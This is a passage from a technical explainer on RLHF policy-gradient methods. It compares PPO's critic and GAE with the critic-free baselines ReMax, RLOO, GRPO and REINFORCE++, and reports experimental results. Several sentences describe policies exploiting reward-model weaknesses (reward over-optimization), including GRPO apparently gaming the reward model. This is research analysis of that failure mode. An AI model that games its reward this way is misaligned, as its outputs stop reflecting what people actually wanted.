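The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ only the one-step error counts. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel out, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

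$$\hat A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}r_i-V_\psi(s_t),$$

the observed return minus the critic's prediction.

For example, a three-token response might receive a final reward of 6 with no KL penalty. The critic predicts 4 from the prompt alone, 5 after the first token and 3 after the second.

| Token | Prediction before it | Prediction or reward after it | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
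|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.81 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Training makes the second token less likely at $\lambda=0$, where its advantage is −2, and more likely at $\lambda=1$, where it is +1. If the critic's prediction of 3 was accurate, the second token was a mistake and the third made up for it. Setting $\lambda=1$ then rewards the mistake in this sample, but other samples, in which later tokens don't make up for it, will correct this. If the prediction of 3 was too low, the second token was fine and $\lambda=0$ wrongly penalizes it. More samples won't correct that error, because the critic will be wrong in the same way each time.

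When the only reward $R$ comes at the end, we can rearrange GAE to show exactly how much weight the critic gets:

$$\hat A_t=\lambda^{T-t}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V_\psi(s_{t+k})-V_\psi(s_t).$$

The weights on $R$ and on the later predictions add up to one. The last term, $V_\psi(s_t)$, is an ordinary baseline, and errors in it cause no bias because it doesn't depend on the token being chosen. The later predictions do depend on that token, so errors in them can cause bias. For example, if the critic overestimates the reward for any text that opens with an apology, the predictions add a false reward for apologizing. At $\lambda=1$ their weight is zero, so even a bad critic can only add noise. At any lower value, the critic's errors bias the gradient.

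Schulman and colleagues consider bias more serious than variance because it can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data. But in their experiments, a little bias was worth accepting. The best values of $\lambda$ were between 0.92 and 0.99 on a pole-balancing task and between 0.96 and 0.99 on a simulated two-legged walker. Relying on the one-step error alone gave poor results. Teaching the same simulated figure to stand up worked about equally well at $\lambda=0.96$ and $\lambda=1$. These experiments used small critics with no more than three hidden layers, and the simulated robots received a reward at every time step. In RLHF, where the reward model's score comes only at the end, Ahmadian and colleagues got the highest reward at $\lambda=1$.

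### How length changes the effect of lambda

In a response of $T$ tokens, the final reward has a weight of $\lambda^{T-1}$ in the first token's advantage, which shrinks quickly as responses get longer. At $\lambda=0.95$, the weight is about 0.08 for a response of 50 tokens and about 0.00004 for one of 200. The first token's advantage in the longer response therefore depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions, and slightly more than half the weight falls on its predictions for the next 14 tokens. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.99 increases the reward's weight at 200 tokens to 0.14, but at 1,000 tokens it is again about 0.00004.

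The reward still reaches early tokens through the critic's predictions, because the loss above trains the critic to predict the full return from every position. But this happens only after the critic has learned which openings lead to high scores, and any mistakes in its predictions distort the signal.

### Baselines that need no critic

A baseline has to be close to the expected reward and independent of the response being evaluated. Several methods can produce one without training a network.

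The baseline that needs the least compute is a moving average of all the rewards seen so far in training. Subtracting it removes an offset that all responses share, such as the 10 points in the first example, but the average is the same for every prompt. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt score 6 and 7, two responses to a hard one score −8 and −7, and the average is −0.5. Training then makes both responses to the easy prompt more likely and both responses to the hard one less likely, when it should teach the policy which response in each pair is better. The average also lags behind current rewards as the policy improves.

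ReMax adapts the baseline to the prompt. The policy generates one extra response *greedily*, by taking the most probable token at every step, and the reward of this response is the baseline:

$$\hat A = R(x,y)-R(x,y^{\mathrm{greedy}}).$$

A sampled response becomes more likely if it scores higher than the policy's greedy response, which is generated by always choosing the most likely next token. Li and colleagues prove that this comparison adds no bias to the gradient estimate, since the greedy response doesn't depend on the sampled one. The method requires generating and scoring one extra response for each prompt, which training doesn't otherwise use.

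Li and colleagues analyze a choice between two responses and show that the greedy baseline can increase variance once the better response dominates. Suppose the rewards are 0 and 1 and the better response has a probability of 0.9. The standard deviation of the gradient estimate is 0.03 without a baseline, 0.27 with the greedy baseline, and 0.24 with the exact expected reward as the baseline. This comparison depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the rewards were 10 and 11, the standard deviation without a baseline would be 3.03, while the greedy and expected-reward baselines would still give 0.27 and 0.24. Li and colleagues argue that extra noise late in training may be useful because it slows over-optimization of the reward model, but they don't test this experimentally.

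Another option is to sample several responses to the same prompt and use them as baselines for each other. With $K$ responses, the *leave-one-out* advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j .$$

*Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) popularized the leave-one-out baseline for sequence models, testing it on planning short routes between 20 points. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Salimans and Knowles. Combining this baseline with REINFORCE gives the algorithm RLOO. It needs no extra responses, because each response is both a training sample and part of the baseline for the others, whereas ReMax generates a response only for comparison. The leave-one-out baseline adds no bias, because the policy samples the responses independently and each response's own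 reward is left out of its baseline.

In the first example, with rewards of 10 and 11, two samples are enough to show the effect of a baseline. Half the time the policy gives the same response twice and the estimate is 0; otherwise it is 0.5. The estimate has the correct mean, 0.25, and a standard deviation of 0.25. Without a baseline, averaging two samples would give a standard deviation of 3.71.

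More samples make the baseline more accurate, but with diminishing returns. If we could subtract the exact expected reward for the prompt, the advantages would have variance $\sigma_R^2$. With $K$ responses per prompt, the leave-one-out baseline multiplies this variance by $K/(K-1)$, which is 2 for two responses, 1.33 for four and 1.14 for eight.

*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) measured the gradient variance directly on a model that compresses images of handwritten digits. With four samples, the logarithm of the variance was 13.81 for REINFORCE without a baseline and 7.06 with a leave-one-out baseline. If these are natural logarithms, the variance fell by a factor of more than 800. The reduction may not be as large for language models, where it depends on how the rewards vary within and between prompts.

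### The group baseline in GRPO

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, also samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt, but it subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The table compares the two methods on four responses with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.87.

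| Reward | Mean of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −2 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.60 |

With four responses in a group, each leave-one-out advantage is exactly 4/3 times the difference between the reward and the group mean. For $G$ responses, the factor is $G/(G-1)$, as Lambert shows algebraically. The group mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response being evaluated, since it includes that response's own reward. This only shrinks the expected gradient by a constant factor, to three quarters of its size for a group of four, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates.

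Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose the four rewards had been 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. The differences between them are a tenth as large as in the original group, but the GRPO advantages are the same, so GRPO trains equally hard on both groups. In the original group, the best response leads the runner-up by 3 points, which means the reward model predicts that people would prefer it 95% of the time. In the second group, it leads by 0.3 points, and the predicted preference is 57%.

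This keeps the size of updates steady when reward scales vary, but it changes what training optimizes by giving more weight to prompts whose responses receive similar rewards. With a learned reward model, some of those small differences may be errors in the model. With verifiable rewards, where each answer is right or wrong, the spread is smallest when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so the division gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division for this reason. Lambert notes that dropping it also has a drawback, because a hard question that the policy answers correctly only once may be especially worth learning from.

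None of these methods distinguishes a response's good tokens from its bad ones. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) points out that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and ReMax and RLOO do too. These methods reduce the noise that comes from differences between prompts, but only the critic addresses the noise that comes from not knowing which tokens earned the reward.

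### What baselines do besides reducing variance

If variance were all that mattered, two baselines that gave the same variance would work equally well. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show that they don't. The baseline with the lowest variance is a weighted average of the rewards,

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]},$$

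in which actions with larger gradients count for more. Moving the baseline up or down from $b^*$ by the same amount raises the variance equally, so the researchers could compare a high baseline with a low one while holding the variance fixed.

They tried this on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that strongly favored the worst one. All 15 runs found the best action when the baseline was 0.5 above $b^*$, but some settled permanently on the second-best when it was 0.5 below. Some runs with $b^*$ itself also headed for the second-best action. When the baseline was the expected reward, which a critic tries to predict, every run went to the best action despite the higher variance. They then proved that in such a problem the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong action with positive probability, while a suitable baseline with more variance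 always leads to the right one.

The sign of the advantage explains this. When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so almost any action the policy samples becomes more likely. The policy then samples that action more often and reinforces it again before it has properly tried the alternatives. A high baseline makes most sampled actions less likely, which slows learning but keeps the policy exploring. Chung and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated grid of four rooms, where the lowest baseline left the agent unable to reach any goal.

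Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, studied a case in which the variance grows without limit as the policy becomes more certain, with or without a baseline. Training with the expected reward as the baseline reaches the best action with probability one, whereas training without a baseline can settle permanently on the wrong action. Since the variance is unbounded in both cases, they conclude that the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. If a policy chooses one action almost every time, its expected reward is almost equal to that action's reward, so the action's advantage is close to zero and repeating it changes the policy little. The other actions therefore keep enough probability for the policy to sample them again eventually.

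A policy can take a long time to move away from a suboptimal action. In one of the simulations, with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action and took about eight million updates to leave it.

These theorems concern *natural* policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its weights and takes especially large steps on unlikely actions. PPO for language models doesn't do this. For the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues proved that a policy choosing between two actions does converge to the better one, although in practice a low baseline could still leave it stuck for a long time. With either method, though, a response becomes more likely when its reward is above the baseline and less likely when it is below. A moving average that lags behind rising rewards therefore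 makes most new responses more likely, whatever their merits, and even an up-to-date average does the same on an easy prompt. A baseline specific to the prompt, whether from a critic or from other responses to that prompt, prevents this.

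## Why might these safeguards matter less when people's preferences supply the reward?

Schulman and colleagues designed PPO for problems in which gradient estimates are noisy and a single bad update can ruin a policy. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that training a language model on human preferences is a much gentler problem. Their argument has five premises:

1. The policy starts from a strong model that has already gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.
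2. At each step, most of the probability falls on a few tokens.
3. Appending a token to a text has no random outcome.
4. The reward comes only at the end, so a whole response can count as one action.
5. Each update changes the policy only slightly.

"Back to Basics" concludes that gradient noise is already low because training starts from a strong model and only a few tokens are likely at each step, so reducing the noise further doesn't justify the bias a critic adds. It argues for ignoring partial responses because each added token changes the text predictably and the reward comes only after the full response. If updates are small, clipping rarely affects them. The paper still supports some variance reduction, since RLOO, the algorithm it favors, subtracts a baseline that adds no bias.

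### A strong starting point

Earlier researchers had reason to distrust REINFORCE on text. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried it on summarization, translation and image captioning, but could never get it to converge in a reasonable time from a random policy. They described the difficulty in terms of perplexity, roughly the number of likely next words at each step, which was about 10,000 for a random model and 50 for a trained one.

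They therefore trained their models on reference texts first. They then switched to REINFORCE a few words at a time, starting from the end of each sentence and working backward. The resulting models beat purely supervised ones on all three tasks. In translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 17.7 to 20.7.

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute such failures to weak starting points. That explanation fits the failure from a random policy, but Ranzato and colleagues also found the gradual handover important, so supervised training alone may not have been enough. Their networks were tiny by later standards, which limits how far the result applies to large pretrained models.

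A weak starting model doesn't always prevent learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) trained a German-to-English model with one pass over its supervised data, then improved it with simulated ratings. Its average sentence score rose by 7.1 points, while a fully trained model's rose by 2.8. But they used a learned critic and reported no REINFORCE run for comparison, so the critic may have made it possible to learn from the weak start.

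Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, tested how much a baseline helps after a warm start. They adapted a translation model trained on European Parliament proceedings to news commentary and TED talks, using one simulated score per translation. Without a baseline, the best versions gained 2.9 BLEU points on the news and 5.2 on the talks. Subtracting a running average of past scores raised the best gains to 4.1 and 5.9. Noise therefore still hurt performance after a warm start, but a baseline that needs no critic removed at least part of the harm.

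### Few likely tokens, many likely responses

Ahmadian and colleagues measured how concentrated the next-token probabilities are in a Llama model they had fine-tuned on dialogue. After the first token of a response, the most probable token at each step had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary together had more than 90%. The first token was much less predictable.

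This describes single tokens, but the reward depends on the whole response. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 at each of 50 steps. The response that always uses the most likely token then has a probability of $0.6^{50}$, or about 8 in a trillion. A typical sampled response would use a less likely token about 20 times.

Even when each token is limited to 16 options, many outputs are possible. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 20-token sentence has about $10^{94}$ possible versions with a vocabulary of 50,000. With 16 options per token, it has about $10^{24}$. Many of these would mean much the same and earn similar rewards, so the count doesn't measure gradient noise. But changing a few tokens can also make a correct answer wrong, and rewards can vary accordingly.

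Concentration also shrinks the gradients less than one might expect. Consider the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits, the numbers that the model turns into probabilities. Its average squared length is

$$1-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)^2 .$$

If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, this would be almost exactly 1. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and the rest is spread thinly, it is about 0.64, only around a third lower. The main benefit of starting from a fine-tuned policy is probably that it samples readable answers of differing quality, whereas a random policy produces gibberish that all scores about equally badly.

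### No randomness outside the policy

The third premise is true by definition for a single response. But the policy's choice of later tokens is still random, which can matter a lot because so many responses are likely.

Deterministic transitions don't clearly distinguish language generation from the tasks PPO was first tested on, because the physics simulators behind standard robot benchmarks also return the same next state for the same state and action. Transitions in language generation also stop being deterministic when outside text, such as a user's reply or a search result, enters partway through an episode.

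Predictable text also favors evaluating partial responses, because training can return to any point in a response and complete it again from there. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) describes a method that estimates the future reward after each word by sampling completions of the caption. The researchers criticized Ranzato and colleagues for assigning every word the reward of the whole sequence, an assumption they call "not true in general". Using the sampled estimates instead made training faster and more stable. Partial responses can therefore be evaluated without a learned critic, though this requires generating more text.

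### A whole response as one action

Treating a response as one action doesn't change the objective. It gives the REINFORCE gradient, which weights every token equally. If each token is treated as an action instead, with GAE's $\lambda$ at 1, a token's weight leaves out the KL penalties on earlier tokens, which it can't affect, and uses a baseline that depends on the text so far. Neither difference changes the expected gradient. The one-action view is therefore a legitimate simplification, but it loses information about which tokens mattered.

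Suppose a single token in a response of $T$ tokens decides the reward, and the gradients of all tokens are independent and equally large. Without a critic, the other $T-1$ tokens contribute only noise, so the number of responses needed to estimate the gradient to a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to $T$. A 1,000-token response would need about 20 times as many samples as a 50-token one. With a perfect critic, the one-step prediction error would be zero for every token except the decisive one, but a real critic first has to learn which token that is.

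The one-action view predates RLHF for large language models. Kreutzer and colleagues worked in a tradition that treats a translation as one action in a decision problem with a single state. Such problems are called "bandit" problems after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a player learns only the payoff of the arm just pulled.

Ahmadian and colleagues also cite Nguyen and colleagues for this view, but the cited paper only partly supports it. Nguyen and colleagues use "bandit" to describe the feedback, which is one score with no information about other translations. Their algorithm treats every word as an action and trains a critic to predict the reward from each partial translation. They rejected REINFORCE because its variance is very high when there are many possible actions.

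Their experience also shows that late rewards make a critic harder to train. They first tried a critic that estimated the value of every possible next word, but couldn't get reasonable results. They blame the lack of rewards along the way and the critic's tendency to overestimate the value of words that the policy rarely chose. A simpler critic that predicted one value for each partial translation worked. The one-action view has since become common in RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun note that many methods treat each prompt as an independent problem with one choice.

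### Small updates

In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, which they take as a sign that the policy changed slowly. This is partly because they used a learning rate of one in a million, the lowest they tried, and took two gradient steps on each batch, the first of which clipping can't affect. A reward learned from preferences doesn't itself keep updates small, and the policy could change faster with larger steps or more reuse of each batch.

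Whether an update is small also depends on what counts as an action. If every token in a 50-token response has a probability ratio of 1.01, each ratio is well within PPO's clipping range, but the ratio for the whole response is about 1.64. In practice, some tokens become more likely and others less, so their ratios partly cancel out. Still, an update that is small for every token can greatly change the probability of the whole response, which is what matters when the response is treated as one action.

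### Which premises depend on human preferences?

None of the five premises requires a reward learned from people. When a program checks the final answer to a math problem, the policy usually still starts from a strong pretrained model, and most of the probability still falls on a few tokens. Appending a token is just as predictable, the reward still comes at the end, and the training settings still affect the size of the updates. If the premises were enough to make PPO's safeguards unnecessary, they should make them unnecessary for verifiable rewards too.

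Short responses are also more typical of preference training. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue experiments with Llama, responses averaged about 60 tokens after training with RLOO, while a worked solution to a hard math problem can run to thousands. Giving every token the same credit does less harm when responses are short.

These safeguards may also matter less because reward models give graded scores. Two acceptable answers usually get slightly different scores, so almost any group of responses provides something to learn from. With right-or-wrong rewards, a policy that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all four attempts in a group about 66% of the time. All the leave-one-out advantages are then zero, and the policy learns nothing from that group.

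Ratings don't need to be finely graded. Nguyen and colleagues rounded their simulated ratings to between two and eleven levels. Six or more levels worked as well as continuous scores, and even with two levels the models improved by at least a point.

A reward model also gives the same response the same score every time, whereas human raters disagree. When Nguyen and colleagues added as much random variation to the rewards as they had found among human raters, the improvement from training fell by about 30%. Training a reward model first keeps this disagreement out of the policy's gradient estimates. But the reward model can still learn mistakes from noisy comparisons, and these become fixed errors in its scores.

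### Errors in the learned reward

The reward model's errors are systematic, so sampling more responses won't average them out. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving in the way people wanted. The last few points of reward may therefore add little, and pursuing them can make responses worse. A simpler algorithm with a slightly lower score might produce responses that people like just as well. When the reward comes from an accurate check of final answers, a higher reward means more correct answers, so there is more to gain from optimizing precisely.

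This makes a critic's extra precision less valuable, but noisy gradients don't necessarily protect against reward errors. A fixed error pushes the policy the same way in every batch, while the direction of noise varies, so a noisy method may only take longer to exploit the same flaw. Ahmadian and colleagues list over-optimization of the reward model among the questions they did not study.

### When rewards barely differ

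Even an accurate reward can be hard to learn from if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the expected gradient for a prompt when rewards lie between −1 and 1:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)]\big\|\;\le\;6\,T\,G\,s^{2/3}.$$

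Here $T$ is the length of the response, $G$ measures how much the logits can change when the weights change, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. If $s$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The limit doesn't depend on the average reward, so a policy can have a tiny gradient while its responses are still poor.

Subtracting the average reward as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so only responses that score above or below average contribute to it. If all the likely responses score about the same, only rare responses can differ much from the average, and their low probability gives them little weight in the gradient.

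A critic can't fix this because it reduces the noise around the expected gradient, which is itself small here. Razin and colleagues separated the two problems using classification tasks with few enough possible outputs to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels, then rewarded a label outside that set. Even without sampling noise, reinforcement learning couldn't reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

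Their result also covers PPO, whose gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each round. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about passages of text, PPO reached an average training reward of 0.10 when it started from the pretrained model and 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or a bonus for randomness lowered the training reward. But when fine-tuning used only 1% of the labeled examples and 40% of the usual steps, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full fine-tuning.

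These results support the premise that a strong start helps, though not because of low noise. Supervised fine-tuning helps by giving the policy a range of responses whose rewards differ. The results also show a drawback of concentrating probability on a few responses, because if those responses all earn the same reward, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. The experiments used small models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

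A narrow spread of rewards also makes the choice of baseline more important. Suppose two responses are equally likely, their rewards differ by $d$, and the baseline is off by $e$ from their average. In the one-weight policy from earlier, the true gradient is $d/4$ and the standard deviation of the estimate is $e/2$. With $e=1$, the noise is twice the gradient when $d=1$ and 20 times the gradient when $d=0.1$. A moving average over all prompts can easily be off by 1. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this problem because its error shrinks as the rewards get closer together.

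*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to learned reward models. It proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the average variance of the reward under the starting policy. This holds even when improvement is measured by the true reward. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the lower bound on the time is 10 times larger. Like the earlier theorem, this one assumes exact gradients.

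They then trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters with RLOO against several reward models, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. One artificial reward model ranked all responses exactly as the stand-in did, but with much smaller differences between scores. The policy improved far more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models, which correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. After one pass over the prompts, improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the artificial one.

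Nguyen and colleagues had seen a similar effect in translation. They imitated harsh raters by raising scores between 0 and 1 to the fourth power, which preserves the ranking but pushes low scores close together. The improvement from training fell by as much as 35%.

Razin and colleagues found that training on a less accurate reward model could work better than training on the stand-in itself during the first couple of passes. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. When they tested public reward models, training on the one with the largest variance raised that model's own score the most, but because the model was inaccurate, this did not lead to a higher true reward.

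## What happens when the critic is removed?

Ahmadian and colleagues tested their argument by removing parts of PPO and comparing the simplified versions on the same prompts with the same reward models. Removing the critic did not worsen the results in their experiments, but the best-performing methods still reduced noise by computing a baseline from other responses to the same prompt.

### The experiment

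They worked with two sets of human comparisons. TL;DR contains 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) contain 112,000 pairs of chatbot replies. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on both datasets. They also trained Llama-7B, on HH only, to see whether the quality of the pretrained model mattered. For each combination of model and dataset, every method used the same reward model.

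The researchers measured the average reward on 1,000 test prompts and how often GPT-4 chose the trained policy's response over a reference. For TL;DR the reference was a human-written summary, and for HH it was the reply that people had preferred. They asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important points without irrelevant detail, or which reply was more helpful. They did not check GPT-4's choices against human judgments.

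### Relying less on the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama on the HH dataset using PPO with GAE's $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. A higher $\lambda$ makes PPO rely less on the critic's predictions, and the reward rose with each increase.

At $\lambda=1$ the critic supplies only a baseline and adds no bias. The sweep therefore shows that, at least with this critic, the bias at lower $\lambda$ hurt more than the noise reduction helped. A more accurate critic would have introduced less bias, so the best $\lambda$ could be lower.

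### Win rates

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's responses to the reference, in percent.

| Method | What the critic does | Responses per prompt | TL;DR | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Baseline and later predictions | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Per-token policy gradient | Baseline only | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with moving average | No critic | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
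| RLOO | No critic | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO | No critic | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The per-token policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping or probability ratio. It beat PPO by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Removing clipping alone made little difference to the reward, so most of this gain probably came from removing the critic's bias.

Replacing the critic with a moving average of past rewards raised the win rates by another 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 percentage points. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these gains may be due to chance. But the critic, a separate network that predicted the reward at every token, did no better than the moving average.

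RLOO with four responses, whose baseline also adds no bias, beat the moving average by 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8 points. The experiment is evidence against accepting a critic's bias to reduce noise, but not against reducing noise itself, since the best results came from the methods with the better baseline.

The gap between PPO and the other methods is less certain than it appears in the table. With Llama, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's averaged 60.6. The shorter replies may have hurt PPO because the judge was looking for helpfulness. Later researchers also questioned how well the PPO runs were tuned.

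### How much of RLOO's lead comes from extra text?

RLOO with four responses generates four times as much text per prompt as PPO or the moving-average method, and Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more sampling time. Averaging the gradient over four responses makes it less noisy whatever the baseline, so the comparison combines the effects of a better baseline and more data.

Their results for another method, RAFT, give some idea of how much the extra responses matter. RAFT also generates several responses to each prompt, but it trains the policy to imitate only the one with the highest reward. With four responses it scored 73.2, 42.1 and 63.3, better than the moving average in all three cases and 0.8 to 4.7 points below RLOO. Generating several responses and comparing them evidently helps even without RLOO's baseline.

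Most of the improvement came from adding a second response. Averaged over the three columns, the win rate was 54.6% for the moving average, 61.3% for RLOO with two responses and 61.9% with four. With Pythia on HH, two responses did better than four.

RLOO has also worked on much larger models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used it rather than PPO to train Llama-3.3-70B, citing earlier results with similar reward models. The policy's score on Arena Hard, an automatically judged set of difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the paper's best reward model but only to 69.8 with another, so changing the reward model while keeping the same algorithm made a difference of 17 points. The paper does not include a PPO run for comparison.

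### ReMax

Li and colleagues replaced the critic with the reward of the policy's greedy response. They argue that a critic is useful when the environment is random or outcomes are slow to simulate. Neither is true of RLHF, where a model of up to 7 billion parameters usually finishes a response within ten seconds.

Their theory covers convergence and variance. ReMax converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ over steps $k$. The variance of its gradient estimate is at most

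$$\frac{c\,r_{\max}^2\,T^2\,S^2}{N},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $r_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward, $T$ the response length, $S$ the largest gradient of any token's log-probability, and $N$ the number of prompts in the batch. Plain REINFORCE satisfies a bound of the same form, so this result shows that the greedy baseline is safe without showing that it helps. Their proof that it can reduce variance covers only a choice between two responses.

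The experiments provide better evidence. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH with REINFORCE without a baseline, with ReMax and with PPO. REINFORCE had diverged on the smaller OPT-1.3B. It did not diverge here, but it was unstable and ended with a lower reward than ReMax. ReMax reached about the same reward as PPO. GPT-4 preferred ReMax's responses to the supervised model's on 81.4% of 805 prompts, and PPO's on 78.3%. With that many prompts, a gap of 3 points could easily be chance, so it is fairest to say that ReMax matched PPO.

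ReMax used much less memory than PPO. The researchers calculated that a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 147 GB in training and 12.6 GB when frozen. PPO with a critic of the same size needs 319 GB, while ReMax needs 172 GB, or 46% less. On four GPUs, one pass over the data took 1.8 hours with ReMax and 2.9 hours with PPO. Part of that difference arose because PPO fit on the GPUs only when the optimizer's data was moved to ordinary memory, which is slow. When ReMax did this too, it took 2.0 hours.

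Longer responses would reduce or reverse ReMax's time saving. If $t_g$ is the time to generate a response and $t_b$ the time to compute gradients and update one model, a PPO step takes about $t_g+2t_b$ and a ReMax step about $2t_g+t_b$, so ReMax is faster only when $t_g<t_b$. In these experiments, the prompt and response together totaled at most 512 tokens. Li and colleagues suggest cutting the greedy response short, since a half-finished response often scores about the same as the complete one. The gradient estimate stays unbiased but becomes slightly noisier.

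Removing the critic did not prevent over-optimization. Training the stronger Mistral-7B with ReMax raised its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 92.8% to 94.8% after 20,000 prompts, but the win rate fell back to 92.8% after 40,000.

### REINFORCE++ and the case against per-prompt statistics

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *REINFORCE++* that computing a baseline and a scale from a few responses to one prompt biases the gradient, makes training unstable and teaches the policy to outscore its other responses instead of writing good ones.

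Their proof of bias applies to dividing by the group's standard deviation, which GRPO does but RLOO and ReMax do not. Hu and colleagues overstate the problem when they warn that GRPO's advantages "explode" if all the rewards in a group are nearly equal. An advantage in a group of $G$ responses cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 1.73 for a group of four. Rescaling can still do harm. Razin and colleagues point out that when rewards barely differ, noise may dominate the gradient estimate, and scaling up the rewards amplifies that noise.

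REINFORCE++ generates one response per prompt, subtracts the batch's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipping and the KL penalty. The mean and standard deviation are stable in a batch of a thousand responses, but *BASIS* (2026) points out that a baseline shared by all prompts may fit any particular prompt poorly.

This weakness did not appear in preference training. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model fitted to about 700,000 human comparisons, and tested the Llama model on difficult chat prompts.

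| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1 and a greedy one | 45.1 | 805 |

GRPO's reward rose faster during training, but its KL divergence from the reference model also grew much more. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO was exploiting the reward model. The comparison did not include PPO.

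These results seem to conflict with those of Ahmadian and colleagues, in which a baseline shared by all prompts did clearly worse than RLOO. REINFORCE++ differs from their moving average in several ways that could matter. It computes the baseline from the current batch, so the baseline doesn't lag behind the policy. It also rescales the advantages and retains clipping.

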